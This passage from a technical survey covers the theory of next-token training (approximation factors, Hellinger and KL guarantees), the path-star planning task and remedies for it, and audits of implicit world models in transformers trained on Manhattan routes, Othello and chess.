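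When the number of parameters d is below √H, the algorithm uses a simpler method, with a factor of order d. It maximizes the likelihood on many combinations of small blocks of data, then compares the fitted models on fresh sequences using the same bounded statistic as the ρ-estimator. In the coin example, most blocks of 1,000 sequences contain no rare sequence. Fitting on those blocks gives a θ near 0, which the comparison then selects.

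The proof that no fast algorithm can do better than order √H starts from Label Cover, a problem in which every node of a graph needs a label and every edge allows only certain pairs of labels at its two ends. It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs where some labelling satisfies every edge from graphs where even the best labelling satisfies only a small fraction of them. A fast method for doing this would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the large class NP.

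Jiang and colleagues turn each graph into a learning problem. The model's parameters represent the labels, each context specifies an edge, and the true tokens are flips of a coin with a bias of order 1/m. The model reproduces the bias only if the labels at both ends of the edge are compatible. The sequence length H is a multiple of m².

If a perfect labelling exists, the matching model has a squared Hellinger distance of at most 2/m. If no labelling comes close to perfect, every model has the wrong bias, by an amount of order 1/m, on a fixed share of contexts. Over roughly m² tokens, the number of ones is then off by an amount of order m. This is comparable to its standard deviation, as in the coin example, so the distance from the true process stays above a fixed level however large m is. A fast learner with a factor far below √H would return a model with a small error whenever the graph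 had a perfect labelling. One could then generate a few sequences from the model and count the ones to tell which of the two cases the graph belonged to. So if NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms, such a learner cannot exist.

This limit assumes that the learner must return a model from the class. In the hard cases, the context contains the direction of the bias, and a model outside the class could read it from there. It is an open question whether fast learners that can return any model can beat √H in general. A developer may therefore gain more from a richer class of models than from a better training algorithm for the existing class.

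### A guarantee in joint KL

Xu and colleagues measure both the learned model and the best model in the class by joint KL. With unlimited data, the approximation factor is then 1 by definition, since log-loss training minimises the joint KL. Their theorem covers limited data. For n training sequences and any small ε above zero, it gives, up to constants,

joint KL of the learned model ≤ (1 + ε) × smallest joint KL in the class + H × G × ln(number of candidates) / (εn).

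G is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio of a token's true probability to the probability the model gives it. The candidates are the next-token rules available at each step, and giving each step its own parameters adds ln H. The factor 1 + ε does not grow with sequence length.

The proof first shows that, on the true prefixes in the data, log-loss training comes close to the best next-token predictions available in the class. It then extends this to the whole distribution of prefixes and adds up the steps with the chain rule, which is exact for KL. For squared Hellinger distance, the sum over steps can be up to H times the joint distance between whole sequences. At θ = 0 in the coin example, the steps after the rare context add up to 0.59, while the joint distance is 0.0002. The sum keeps growing with every wrong token, even after a sequence is certain to be wrong and the joint distance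 can hardly rise further.

A small ε is necessary because, with limited data, we cannot always tell which of two poor models is slightly better. Xu and colleagues give an example with a nearly fair coin and two candidate models, which give heads probabilities of ¾ and ¼. If the true probability is either 0.501 or 0.499, 10,000 flips are not enough to determine reliably which model is closer. A wrong choice adds 0.0022 to the joint KL. This is much more than the 1/n scale of the last term, but only about 1.5% of the best model's joint KL of 0.14, so a small ε is large enough to allow for it.

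The growth with H is now in the last term, which more data can reduce. With a million candidates, 10,000 training sequences and G = 1, this term is 0.14 for 100 tokens and 14 for 10,000 tokens, ignoring constants. The number of training sequences has to grow in proportion to their length to keep the term below 2, where Pinsker's inequality stops being useful.

Xu and colleagues prove that this linear growth is unavoidable when each step has its own parameters. In their construction, the learner must identify a separate distribution at every step, and the errors add up. They extend the conclusion to shared parameters by noting that the true process may lie outside the shared class. That argument is incomplete because even the best shared model would then have part of this error, and that part would remain with unlimited data.

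A simple case still supports the conclusion. Suppose one prompt has probability 1/n, and two models with shared parameters differ only in what they write after it. One gives each token a ¾ chance of being 1, the other ¼, and one of the two models is correct. About 37% of training sets of n examples do not contain the prompt, and the learner can then only guess. For sequences of length H, a wrong guess adds 0.55 × H/n to the joint KL but at most 2/n to the squared Hellinger distance, whatever the length. This is why the horizon-free theorem that Foster and colleagues proved in Hellinger distance for a correct class does not carry over to KL.

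The paper also gives a lower bound proportional to H² for model classes whose steps depend on one another. The proof works only when H × G is below 4, so it does not establish this growth for long sequences.

The main theorem depends on G being finite. If the best model gives probability zero to something that happens once in a million sequences, its joint KL is infinite, even though the average of any score between 0 and 1 would differ by at most about a millionth. Rohatgi and colleagues chose Hellinger distance partly for this reason. Xu and colleagues report no large experiments, so the sizes of G and the constants for a real language model are unknown.

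### Does the amplification come from the metric?

Xu and colleagues call the growth of the approximation factor with H a "metric-induced artifact". The coin example is a fair test of this claim because it satisfies their theorem's assumptions. The true probability of a token is never more than about twice the model's, so G is ln 2.

The theorem holds in the example. Minimizing log loss selects θ = 1, the model with the smallest joint KL in the class. That KL stays near 0.44 at any sequence length, so by Pinsker's inequality the gap between the model's average score and the true average is at most about 0.47. The actual gap for the worst scoring rule is about 0.20, also at any length. But the class also contains θ = 0, whose largest gap is only 1/H for sequences of H tokens, or 0.0001 when H = 10,000.

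Changing the metric does not change the trained model. The factor falls from about 300 to 1 because the best available model scores 0.44 under joint KL instead of 0.0002. Under joint KL, θ = 0 even looks worse than θ = 1. The amplification also occurs in total variation, not just in Hellinger distance, with the learned model about 2,000 times worse than the best one. Xu and colleagues are right that the ratio depends on the metric, but the trained model does the same avoidable damage to the common context whichever metric is used.

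The term "amplification" can also mislead, because the learned model's gap in the example stays at 0.20 as sequences get longer. The ratio grows because the best model improves as the rare context becomes rarer.

The KL theorem bounds how far the trained model can fall short on any score. If some model in the class has a small joint KL, log-loss training with enough data will find one nearly as close, and Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit that applies to every score. The Hellinger results show whether the same class could have provided a much better model. An auditor who has only a KL bound of 0.47 cannot tell whether the class is too limited or the training objective led to a poor model within it. The remedy depends on the cause, since a limited class needs a richer model, while in the coin example the class already contained a better one.

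In this case, testing each context separately would reveal the problem. Over 100 rollouts after the common context, the average number of ones would be 25 too high, with a standard error of 5, but the average log loss on a large test set would rank θ = 1 first. The bounded pairwise comparison is also practical if an auditor has several candidate models and can obtain the probabilities they give to held-out sequences, because there are few pairs to compare.

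These theorems are most informative when some model in the class is close to the true process over whole sequences. For long natural text, there may be no such model. If each token independently adds a squared Hellinger distance of 0.001, the joint distance after 10,000 tokens is 1.99 out of a possible 2, and it no longer matters whether the approximation factor is 1 or 10,000. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that this notion of misspecification suits the training of language models on general text. When the best model is this far from the true process, no useful guarantee can cover every possible score, so the evaluator has to choose the scores that matter for the task and measure them on rollouts.

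## A path-finding task with easy steps and one hard choice

Training on log loss can fail even when the class contains a perfect model and the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates this with the path-star task. In a path-star graph, several arms of equal length extend from a centre. The model receives the graph's edges in random order, followed by the centre and the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them.

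For example, suppose the edges are

61→18, 12→29, 40→7, 84→2, 12→5, 7→33, 29→84, 12→40, 5→61

and the task is to get from 12 to 18. The answer is 12, 5, 61, 18. It is easy to find by working backwards, because only 61 leads to 18, only 5 leads to 61 and only 12 leads to 5. Working forwards, there are three arms to choose from at 12 and no choices after that. The numbers change from one graph to the next, so memorising a map does not help.

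### How teacher forcing permits a shortcut

Under teacher forcing, the input already contains "12, 5" when the model has to predict 61. Only one edge starts at 5, so the model can find that edge and copy its other end. The same lookup gives 18 after 61, and it requires no information about the destination.

This lookup fails for the first node after the centre because three edges start at 12. To choose 5 reliably, the model has to trace the arm back from 18 before it writes anything.

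Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the shortcut deprives this choice of useful training signal. The later nodes of the answer are also the intermediate results of the backward trace, so they could have guided training towards that trace one lookup at a time. But a transformer quickly learns the forward lookup, after which the loss on those nodes is almost zero and they hardly affect the parameters. Only the first node still has a substantial loss, and a partly correct trace does not reduce it. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, a learner without partial feedback might have to search 100,000 combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that their task can be easier because every step of the trace is the same operation, so a learner biased towards repeating one operation would have only ten to try.

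Averaging accuracy over all steps hides the failure at the first one. Suppose a graph has five arms and each path takes nine steps. A model that guesses the first node and looks up the rest scores 20% on the first step and 100% on the other eight, an average of 91%, but only 20% of its rollouts are right. Treating the errors as independent would give an estimate of 0.91⁹, or about 43%, which is still more than twice the actual rate. On paths of 99 steps, the average would rise to 99.2%, while the share of correct rollouts would stay at 20%. Reporting accuracy separately for each position would show the failure.

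### Failure without accumulated error

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch, GPT-2 Large (a pretrained 36-layer transformer), and Mamba (a recurrent design). In each experiment, they trained the model on 200,000 graphs of a single shape, with node numbers below 100, and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The models generally fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs they did no better than picking an arm at random. With five arms, they wrote the right path 19.1%, 19.4% and 20.2% of the time.

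The table gives the percentage of correct paths for GPT-2 Large. The number of nodes includes the centre, and the last two columns give results with the changes in training described below.

| Graph | Random arm | Ordinary training | Teacherless | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
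| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

To test for the shortcut, the researchers started the models down a randomly chosen arm. Except on graphs with 20 arms, which were hard to fit even in training, the models followed the arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the destination.

In another check, the 12-layer transformer was given the correct first node and generated the rest. Its accuracy barely fell, even on paths of length 40, so accumulated error, which a later section examines in long answers, does not explain the failure. Exposure bias cannot explain it either, because the model makes the decisive choice before it has generated any node of its own. DAgger would help little here because it collects advice for situations that follow a mistake.

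The result does not contradict the guarantee that Foster and colleagues proved for maximum likelihood, because their bound is uninformative here. For a 12-layer transformer with roughly 20 million parameters at 16 bits each, the bound on squared Hellinger distance would be about 2,200, but that distance can never exceed 2. A class this large contains many models that fit all 200,000 training graphs but do no better than guessing on new ones.

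A program added afterwards to check the output and backtrack could make such a model succeed at this task, although Bachmann and Nagarajan claim that no such program could. Since the model follows any arm reliably, the program could start it down each arm in turn and keep the path that ends in the right place. But just sampling more answers may not be enough. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general language model, on graphs with 25 arms before any training on the task. The model concentrated its probability on a wrong arm and solved none of 50 problems in 16 attempts each, while random guessing would have solved about half.

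### Training that looks further ahead

The task becomes easy if the model writes the path in reverse, from the destination to the centre, because every step is then a simple lookup. With this order, all three designs exceeded 96% on graphs with up to ten arms. But this approach requires knowing the convenient order in advance, which nobody does for most text.

Teacherless training keeps the original order but replaces the true answer nodes in the input with identical dummy tokens. The model has to predict the whole path from the graph and the destination alone, so it has no previous node to look up. With this training, GPT-2 Large solved several graphs that it had failed on before. It learned the later nodes first, which is consistent with working backwards. Models are hard to train this way, though. The 12-layer transformer succeeded only on the smallest graph, and Mamba succeeded on none.

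Less drastic changes also work. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps ordinary next-token training but changes half of the training examples by inserting some later nodes, marked with special tokens, before the first choice. On graphs with five arms of five nodes, this raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model from 20% to 100%, even when it wrote the path directly. On graphs with two arms of ten nodes, the model stayed near chance when it wrote the path directly, but reached 91% when it first generated a few later nodes as a subgoal.

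Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, add outputs that predict several future tokens from the same true prefix during training, then generate text with the ordinary next-token output alone. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of the amount of data, while training to predict one extra token reached 100% with 500,000 examples.

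Their analysis of a smaller case, with three nodes per path, explains how this can happen. At the centre node, the extra output has to predict the destination, which is in the prompt. This trains the first layer to attend to the destination, and the second layer can then find the node that leads to it. In ordinary training, the training signals for the two layers are entangled, and the model does not learn this solution.

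Multi-token training also helps when there is no shortcut to block. Huang and colleagues tested it on binary trees, where every step of the path requires a choice, so the previous node never determines the next. Ordinary training improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. The gain varies widely between tasks. Predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% on 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, but only from 60.3% to 64.9% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.

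Results for different methods are not always comparable. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points out that some studies generate new graphs for every training batch, which is easier than learning from the original fixed set of 200,000.

### Is the task a special case?

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (2024), Arvid Frydenlund of the University of Toronto reproduces the failure but disputes what it implies about next-token prediction. Small left-to-right transformers failed in all 11 runs at every graph size, even with two million training examples. They also failed when they had to predict only the first node, as GPT-2 Large had in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments. So the choice of first node is hard even without the shortcut, and the shortcut uses up the supervision that could have made it easier.

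The random order of the edges mattered a great deal. When Frydenlund kept the edges of each arm together and in order, and put the question before the graph, every run succeeded on graphs with up to five arms. In that format, the first node is always a fixed number of positions before the destination, so the model does not need to trace the arm. He also proved that a left-to-right transformer can represent a solution for shuffled edges, so the obstacle in that case is learning the solution.

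*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) reports several small changes that make the shuffled task learnable on small graphs. For example, the question can name any node on the arm instead of always naming its end. The named node is then sometimes only one, two or three steps from the centre, so the training data include easier versions of the same backward trace. The forward lookup remains available, so a model can learn the task without that lookup being blocked.

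Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty lies in reconstructing an arm from scattered edges, not in planning. As evidence, he asked models to match each first node with the end of its arm before answering, which involves no choice between arms. They learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. He doubts that the failure extends to more complex tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that it might affect story-writing, where an author must plan the resolution before writing the conflict, but did not test this. Frydenlund's remedies stop working as graphs grow, so they do not show that ordinary training is adequate for larger searches.

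It also matters whether the graph is supplied in the prompt or memorised in the model's weights, a distinction made in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025). The models trained on street routes in the next section are in the second situation, because the map is the same for every trip.

Larger models can solve some graphs that smaller ones cannot, but they still fail on others. Thankaraj and colleagues trained a Llama model with three billion parameters in the ordinary way. It solved graphs with two or five arms of five nodes, but did no better than chance on graphs with 20 arms or with two arms of ten nodes.

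Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured the longest arm a model can trace without writing down steps. They asked only for the first node and counted a depth as reached if accuracy was detectably above chance for at least one number of arms. A small transformer trained from scratch reached three nodes beyond the centre. Fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt and its reasoning turned off, reached seven. The small transformer's success is compatible with the earlier complete failure, because the shortest arms Bachmann and Nagarajan tested had four nodes beyond the centre, although Xu, Jettkant and Ruis present the two results as contrary.

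Training models to write out the backward steps before answering removed the difficulty at every length tested. These models solved graphs with arms of 20 nodes after only 20 training updates.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Developers often have no worked solutions to train on. They can instead use reinforcement learning on outcomes, where the model generates its own reasoning and receives a reward if the final answer is right. This training doesn't use true prefixes, so the teacher-forcing shortcut cannot arise. But the model has to reach the right answer some of the time to learn from the reward.

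Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on graphs with ten arms of ten nodes each. The model never found a correct path, so it received no reward and did not improve. Three methods meant to help with rare rewards also failed. Replacing half the training set with graphs with five arms of five nodes each solved the problem. Graphs with only two arms did not help, because the model learned to explore two arms and stop. Graphs with five arms of two nodes each did not help either, because the model learned a simple lookup. A mixture of all these sizes worked, so a developer does not need to know the right difficulty in advance.

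Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues proved a related result for a different puzzle in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026). The prompt contains the shuffled edges of two separate chains and a starting node. The model has to name the end of the chain that contains this node, and it may write other nodes first. The reward depends only on which of the two ends it reaches.

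The proof requires enough easy examples, those that start within a fixed number of steps of the end. If their share of the data stays above zero as the chains get longer, a simplified one-layer transformer learns to follow the chain node by node. The training time needed grows at most with the square of the chain length, and the learned method works from any starting node. The model must also begin with a slight preference for forward steps over backward ones. The theorem also assumes that the data contain no examples of intermediate difficulty, but experiments suggest that this is unnecessary.

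If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, such as a tenth, training barely changes the model's rollouts for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The change is measured in total variation. On a long route, the untrained model will almost certainly jump to a distant node, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. Its average reward is therefore about one half, and a slightly stronger preference for forward steps makes no noticeable difference. The same small change does raise the reward when the model starts near the end of a chain.

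Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations. On test problems of difficulty 15, the model reached 52.9% accuracy when trained only on that difficulty and 96.2% when trained on an even mixture of difficulties 1 to 15. A mixture of difficulties 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, although it contained no problems as hard as those in the test. Training on very simple problems alone did not work.

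## Taxi routes and chess games: legal moves without a consistent map

An implicit world model is the knowledge of places and the moves between them that a sequence model stores in its weights. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models chose was legal, but their outputs did not fit any consistent street map.

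### Learning Manhattan from directions

The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the models never saw it. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions such as N or SW, followed by an end token. Vafa and colleagues built three training sets:

- **Shortest paths:** 2.9 million sequences, each giving the shortest route between the pickup and drop-off points of a real taxi ride.
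- **Noisy shortest paths:** 31 million sequences, computed in the same way after adding random delays to the streets to imitate traffic.
- **Random walks:** 91 million sequences that start anywhere and take every turn at random. The destination is wherever the walk ends.

The models did well on the usual measures. For origin-destination pairs not seen in training, they wrote a valid route 96% to 99% of the time. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route in 97% of cases. Under teacher forcing, the models' top choice was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time. Vafa and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the taxi's current intersection from a model's internal activations. It was correct in at least 91% of cases.

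### Why legal moves are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model can generate exactly the legal sequences if it gives positive probability to exactly the legal moves at every step. But they also show that a model can come very close to meeting this condition on single steps without encoding any information about the state.

Their example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Two players drop disks into the columns until the board is full, and a move is legal unless its column is full. A column can hold any number of disks from 0 to 1,000, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of all possible states. In those states, a model that ignores the board and chooses each column with probability 1/7 always makes a legal move.

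Two boards with the same legal next moves can differ in which longer continuations are legal. Suppose column 3 has room for two more disks on board A and three on board B, and the boards are otherwise the same. One or two disks in column 3 are legal on both boards, but a third is legal only on B. The sequence "3, 3, 3" belongs to what Vafa and colleagues call the Myhill–Nerode boundary, the set of continuations that are legal from one state but not the other and that end at the first move where legality differs. By a theorem from the 1950s, any two states that differ in what can legally follow have such a continuation, but it may be hard to find by chance. For one pair of boards in the paper, about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are legal on both.

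### Compression and distinction

Trained models give every token some probability, so an auditor needs a rule for when a model accepts a continuation. Vafa and colleagues count it as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above 1%. In their tests, a state is an intersection and a destination.

The compression test checks whether two histories that reach the same state allow the same continuations:

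1. Pick a state at random, and generate two different histories of equal length that lead to it.
2. Sample 30 continuations from the model after the first history.
3. Check whether the model also accepts all 30 after the second history. One rejected token in one continuation is enough to fail the pair.

The distinction test checks whether two different states allow different continuations:

1. Pick two states at random, and generate a history that leads to each.
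2. List the true boundary, using continuations of up to five turns. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.
3. Sample continuations from the model, and collect those it accepts only after the first history. Precision is the share of these that really are legal from the first state only.

An auditor needs both tests. The Connect-4 model accepts every move after every history, so it always passes the compression test but has zero recall.

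| Training data | Legal top choice | Probe finds intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The true map would score 100% on every measure. The random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly but fails the compression test for half the states.

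That failure rate makes the model look less accurate than it is, because the test is strict. If each continuation has 40 turns, the model has 1,200 chances to fail on each pair. With independent errors, wrongly rejecting just one turn in about 1,700 would make it fail half of all pairs. When Vafa and colleagues tested only one turn ahead, the random-walk model scored 100%.

The results also depend on the threshold. In a smaller run, the random-walk model's compression precision was 16% with a threshold of 10%, 46% with 1%, 79% with 0.01% and 99% with 0.0001%. At the lowest threshold, the model accepts nearly everything, and its recall falls to 11%. At 0.01%, its distinction precision was 100% and its recall 97%, so it came much closer to the true map than the main results suggest, although Vafa and colleagues conclude that it is incoherent at every threshold. The two shortest-path models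 did poorly on distinction at every threshold, with a recall of at most 34%.

The training data can explain much of this difference. The shortest-path set contains one route for each origin-destination pair, so a model that matched it perfectly would give every other legal turn a probability of zero. The set also lacks coverage of the test histories, which are random walks and hardly ever appear in shortest-path data.

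### Detours

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether these weaknesses matter in practice. While a model generated a route, they replaced some of its turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination within the length limit. The table gives the percentage of valid routes for different probabilities of replacing a turn.

| Training data | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
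| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes average about 40 turns, so with a replacement probability of 1%, about a third of them contain a replaced turn. About the same share failed, which suggests that one unexpected turn was usually enough to make a route fail. Shortest routes never show how to recover from a wrong turn, and Pomerleau's recordings of a competent driver had the same gap. The model trained on random walks, which are full of pointless turns, handled detours far better. It did worse when the researchers substituted the legal turn it had ranked lowest. With three-quarters of turns replaced this way, 51% of its routes were valid.

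Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in two existing models of the board game Othello. The model trained on tournament games had a compression precision of 0%, and the one trained on synthetic games had 98%. When a random legal move was substituted 10% of the time, the tournament model completed 5% of its games without an illegal move, and the synthetic model completed 97%. Tournament games are worse training data here because they leave out most legal positions.

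### A wrong map or a lost position

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, using 6,400 routes sampled between randomly chosen intersections. An algorithm traced each route on the true map and added a false street only when the route could not continue without one. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a control, they took correct routes and put random errors into the same share of them as contained errors in the model's output. The map built from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's errors were more than occasional mistakes.

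The control rules out isolated mistakes, but a model with a good map could still produce many false turns in a row if it lost track of its position and continued from the wrong intersection. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that this is what happens.

They averaged the random-walk model's activations to get a vector for each intersection. To test whether the model uses these vectors, they subtracted the vector for the taxi's current intersection and added the one for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that led from the new position to the destination. With vectors for random intersections, it chose that turn in 8% of cases. The activations also contain information about the streets. Linear probes predicted which intersection a legal turn would lead to with 89% accuracy, even at intersections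 left out of the probes' training.

The vectors for thousands of intersections overlap because they share a small part of the model's internal space. Beckmann and colleagues found that when the signal for the current position weakens, the vector for a wrong intersection can become the strongest, and the model may then output a turn that is legal there but not at the current intersection. Often the turn is still legal, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar vectors.

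The signal weakens most late in a ride when the destination is still far away. This is rare in training because a random walk seldom gets far from its start. The origin and destination are typically nine moves apart in the training data, but 32 apart in the reconstruction test. States at least 60 moves into a ride and still 20 or more moves from the destination make up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the reconstruction test. Distribution shift therefore accounts for part of the tangled map.

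By the same explanation, a low compression score does not show that the model treats the two histories as different places, because the test also measures how reliably the model handles long continuations. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, they could read the correct shared intersection from the activations after both histories. When they kept the histories fixed and moved the destination farther away, compression precision fell from 98% to 17%.

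But a lost position explains only part of the failures. Beckmann and colleagues added the correct position vector after every move, which raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success in a test with adversarial detours rose from 63% to 72%, and compression precision rose from 52% to 69%. Either the correction was imperfect or the model has other faults.

Their defence also does not extend to the shortest-path models. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the random-walk model, but only 13% in the shortest-path model and 17% in the noisy shortest-path model, so those two models seem to lack an accurate map.

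The remedy for illegal turns depends on their cause. If the model has a good map but loses its position in unfamiliar situations, training on more such situations could help, as could longer training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that after six passes through the random-walk data instead of one, 85% of routes were valid when three in four turns were replaced at random, compared with 74% in the original study. Compression precision was 65%. Also training the model to predict its own next internal state raised these figures to 95% and 71%. For the shortest-path data, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several future turns improves compression precision.

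### An opponent that seeks illegal replies

Random detours can miss a model's weaknesses. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) search for them deliberately. They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every possible legal history, and they try to disprove soundness by finding a legal history after which the model chooses an illegal move. Unlike the compression and distinction tests, this method needs no probability threshold.

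They trained 24 small transformers on chess games written as lists of moves. In each test game, an adversary plays White and the model plays Black, starting from a ten-move opening taken from the training data. The adversary makes only legal moves. It wins if the model replies with an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game has ended. Balogh and Jelasity compared five rules for choosing White's move:

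- **Illegal-move oracle:** the move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.
- **Board-state oracle:** the move after which a probe's reconstruction of the board is most wrong.
- **Adversarial detour:** the legal move that the model considers least likely, as in the Manhattan test.
- **Random move:** any legal move.
- **Model's own move:** the legal move that the model considers most likely.

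No model was sound, and the illegal-move oracle was always the strongest attack. The table gives results for ordinary next-token training. Its last column uses a variant of the illegal-move oracle that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Random moves succeed | Illegal-move oracle succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95% | 100% |
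| 2 million random | 99.1% | 85% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67% | 99% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.4% | 82% | 100% |
| 8 million by the chess engine Stockfish | 99.8% | 15% | 64% |
| 16 million by people on Lichess | 99.9% | 11% | 48% |

The model trained on ten million random games makes an illegal move 0.14% of the time in ordinary games. If errors were independent, 50 replies would include an illegal one about 7% of the time, but the adversary gets the model to make an illegal move in nearly every game.

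Some of these successes are less serious than an illegal move. Against this model, about half of the basic illegal-move oracle's wins came from wrongly predicted game endings. Games could also continue past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data, and many of the models suddenly became very unreliable beyond that length.

The models trained on Stockfish and Lichess games look the most robust, which seems to contradict the Othello result. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that these models play strategically good moves and so keep the game close to familiar positions. The models' games were also shorter, which left fewer chances for an error. Against random moves, the Lichess model's games lasted about 50 moves after the opening, compared with about 132 for a model trained to spread its probability evenly over all legal moves.

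Results from unfamiliar openings support the first explanation. With human openings from the training data, the basic illegal-move oracle beat the Lichess model in about 39% of games. After random legal openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves, the oracle won 67%, 79% and 86% of games. Testing only with human openings would have greatly overestimated this model's soundness.

### What the board probes show

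The board-state oracle misled the probe but was a weak attack on the model. For the models trained on the largest datasets, at most 19% of the illegal moves the oracle provoked would have been legal on the board the probe reconstructed. Training the model and the probe together raised the probe's accuracy to nearly 100% on the larger datasets but did little to improve soundness. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the reconstructed board has no causal role in most of their models.

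Their evidence is narrower than that, because it comes from linear probes on the last layer. They compared two gradients, which show how small changes in the activations would affect the probe and the next-move prediction. The gradients were almost at right angles, so the probe and the prediction depend on different features of that layer. The model may still use a representation of the board in earlier layers. In the Manhattan model, Beckmann and colleagues got their best results by editing layer 11 of 48, where average vectors worked better than the directions found by linear probes (93% against at most 59%). Nobody has yet reported the same edits on these chess models.

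Both studies show that a probe's accuracy is not enough to establish how a model chooses its moves. An auditor has to change the representation and check whether the output changes as expected.

### Average cases and worst cases

An average-case audit estimates how often a model fails on histories drawn from some distribution, while an attacker searches for a history on which it fails. For someone playing ordinary chess against the model trained on ten million games, the relevant figure is its error rate of 0.14% per move. If an opponent can gain from an illegal reply, the attack's success rate matters more. To find such a failure with the illegal-move oracle, an attacker needs access to the model's probabilities and about 10 to 20 times as much computing as the simpler attacks require.

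A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe, since a stronger attack or a different opening may succeed. For the Lichess model, the board-state oracle won only about 6% of games that began with familiar openings, a result that alone would have made the model look safer than it was.

A developer can also measure average accuracy on several distributions, an approach that falls between these two kinds of audit. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained models on ten million human games to report the complete position after every move. The training target is the state itself, so failures can't be explained by a lack of direct training on the state. At the largest size, about 40 million parameters, four designs got 99.95% to 99.99% of positions exactly right in new human games, and 96.6% to 99.0% in random legal games of the same lengths. In full-length random games, which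 tend to be longer, the best model got about 80% right.

The ranking of the designs also changed. Gated DeltaNet came second on the random games of normal length but last on the longer ones, with 61%. A position counts as correct only if the model also gets details such as the move number right, so some of the decline may come from having to count past the game lengths common in training. Even so, all four models were almost perfect on human games, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the decline.

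All these audits depend on known rules. A chess program can list the legal moves in any position, and the street map shows which histories end at the same intersection. The compression and distinction tests require a world with a finite number of states and fixed transitions. The adversarial method requires only a way to check whether a move is legal, so it also applies to more complicated rules. For a medical history or a news article, nobody has a complete list of valid continuations, and an auditor cannot be certain which histories should count as equivalent.

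### Tests of general language models

The models above are small and learned a single task from scratch. Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models, using puzzles in which three people sit in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had only one solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. Its compression precision was 21%, and the eight models tested ranged from 8% to 53%. These results are from 2024, and the models are now obsolete.

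Later tests have mostly used chess. In *ChessArena* (2025), GPT-4.1 made legal moves about 98% of the time when the prompt listed them, but only 68% to 75% of the time when it did not. In blindfold play, where models received only the moves, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking successfully reconstructed the board 5% and 1% of the time, respectively.

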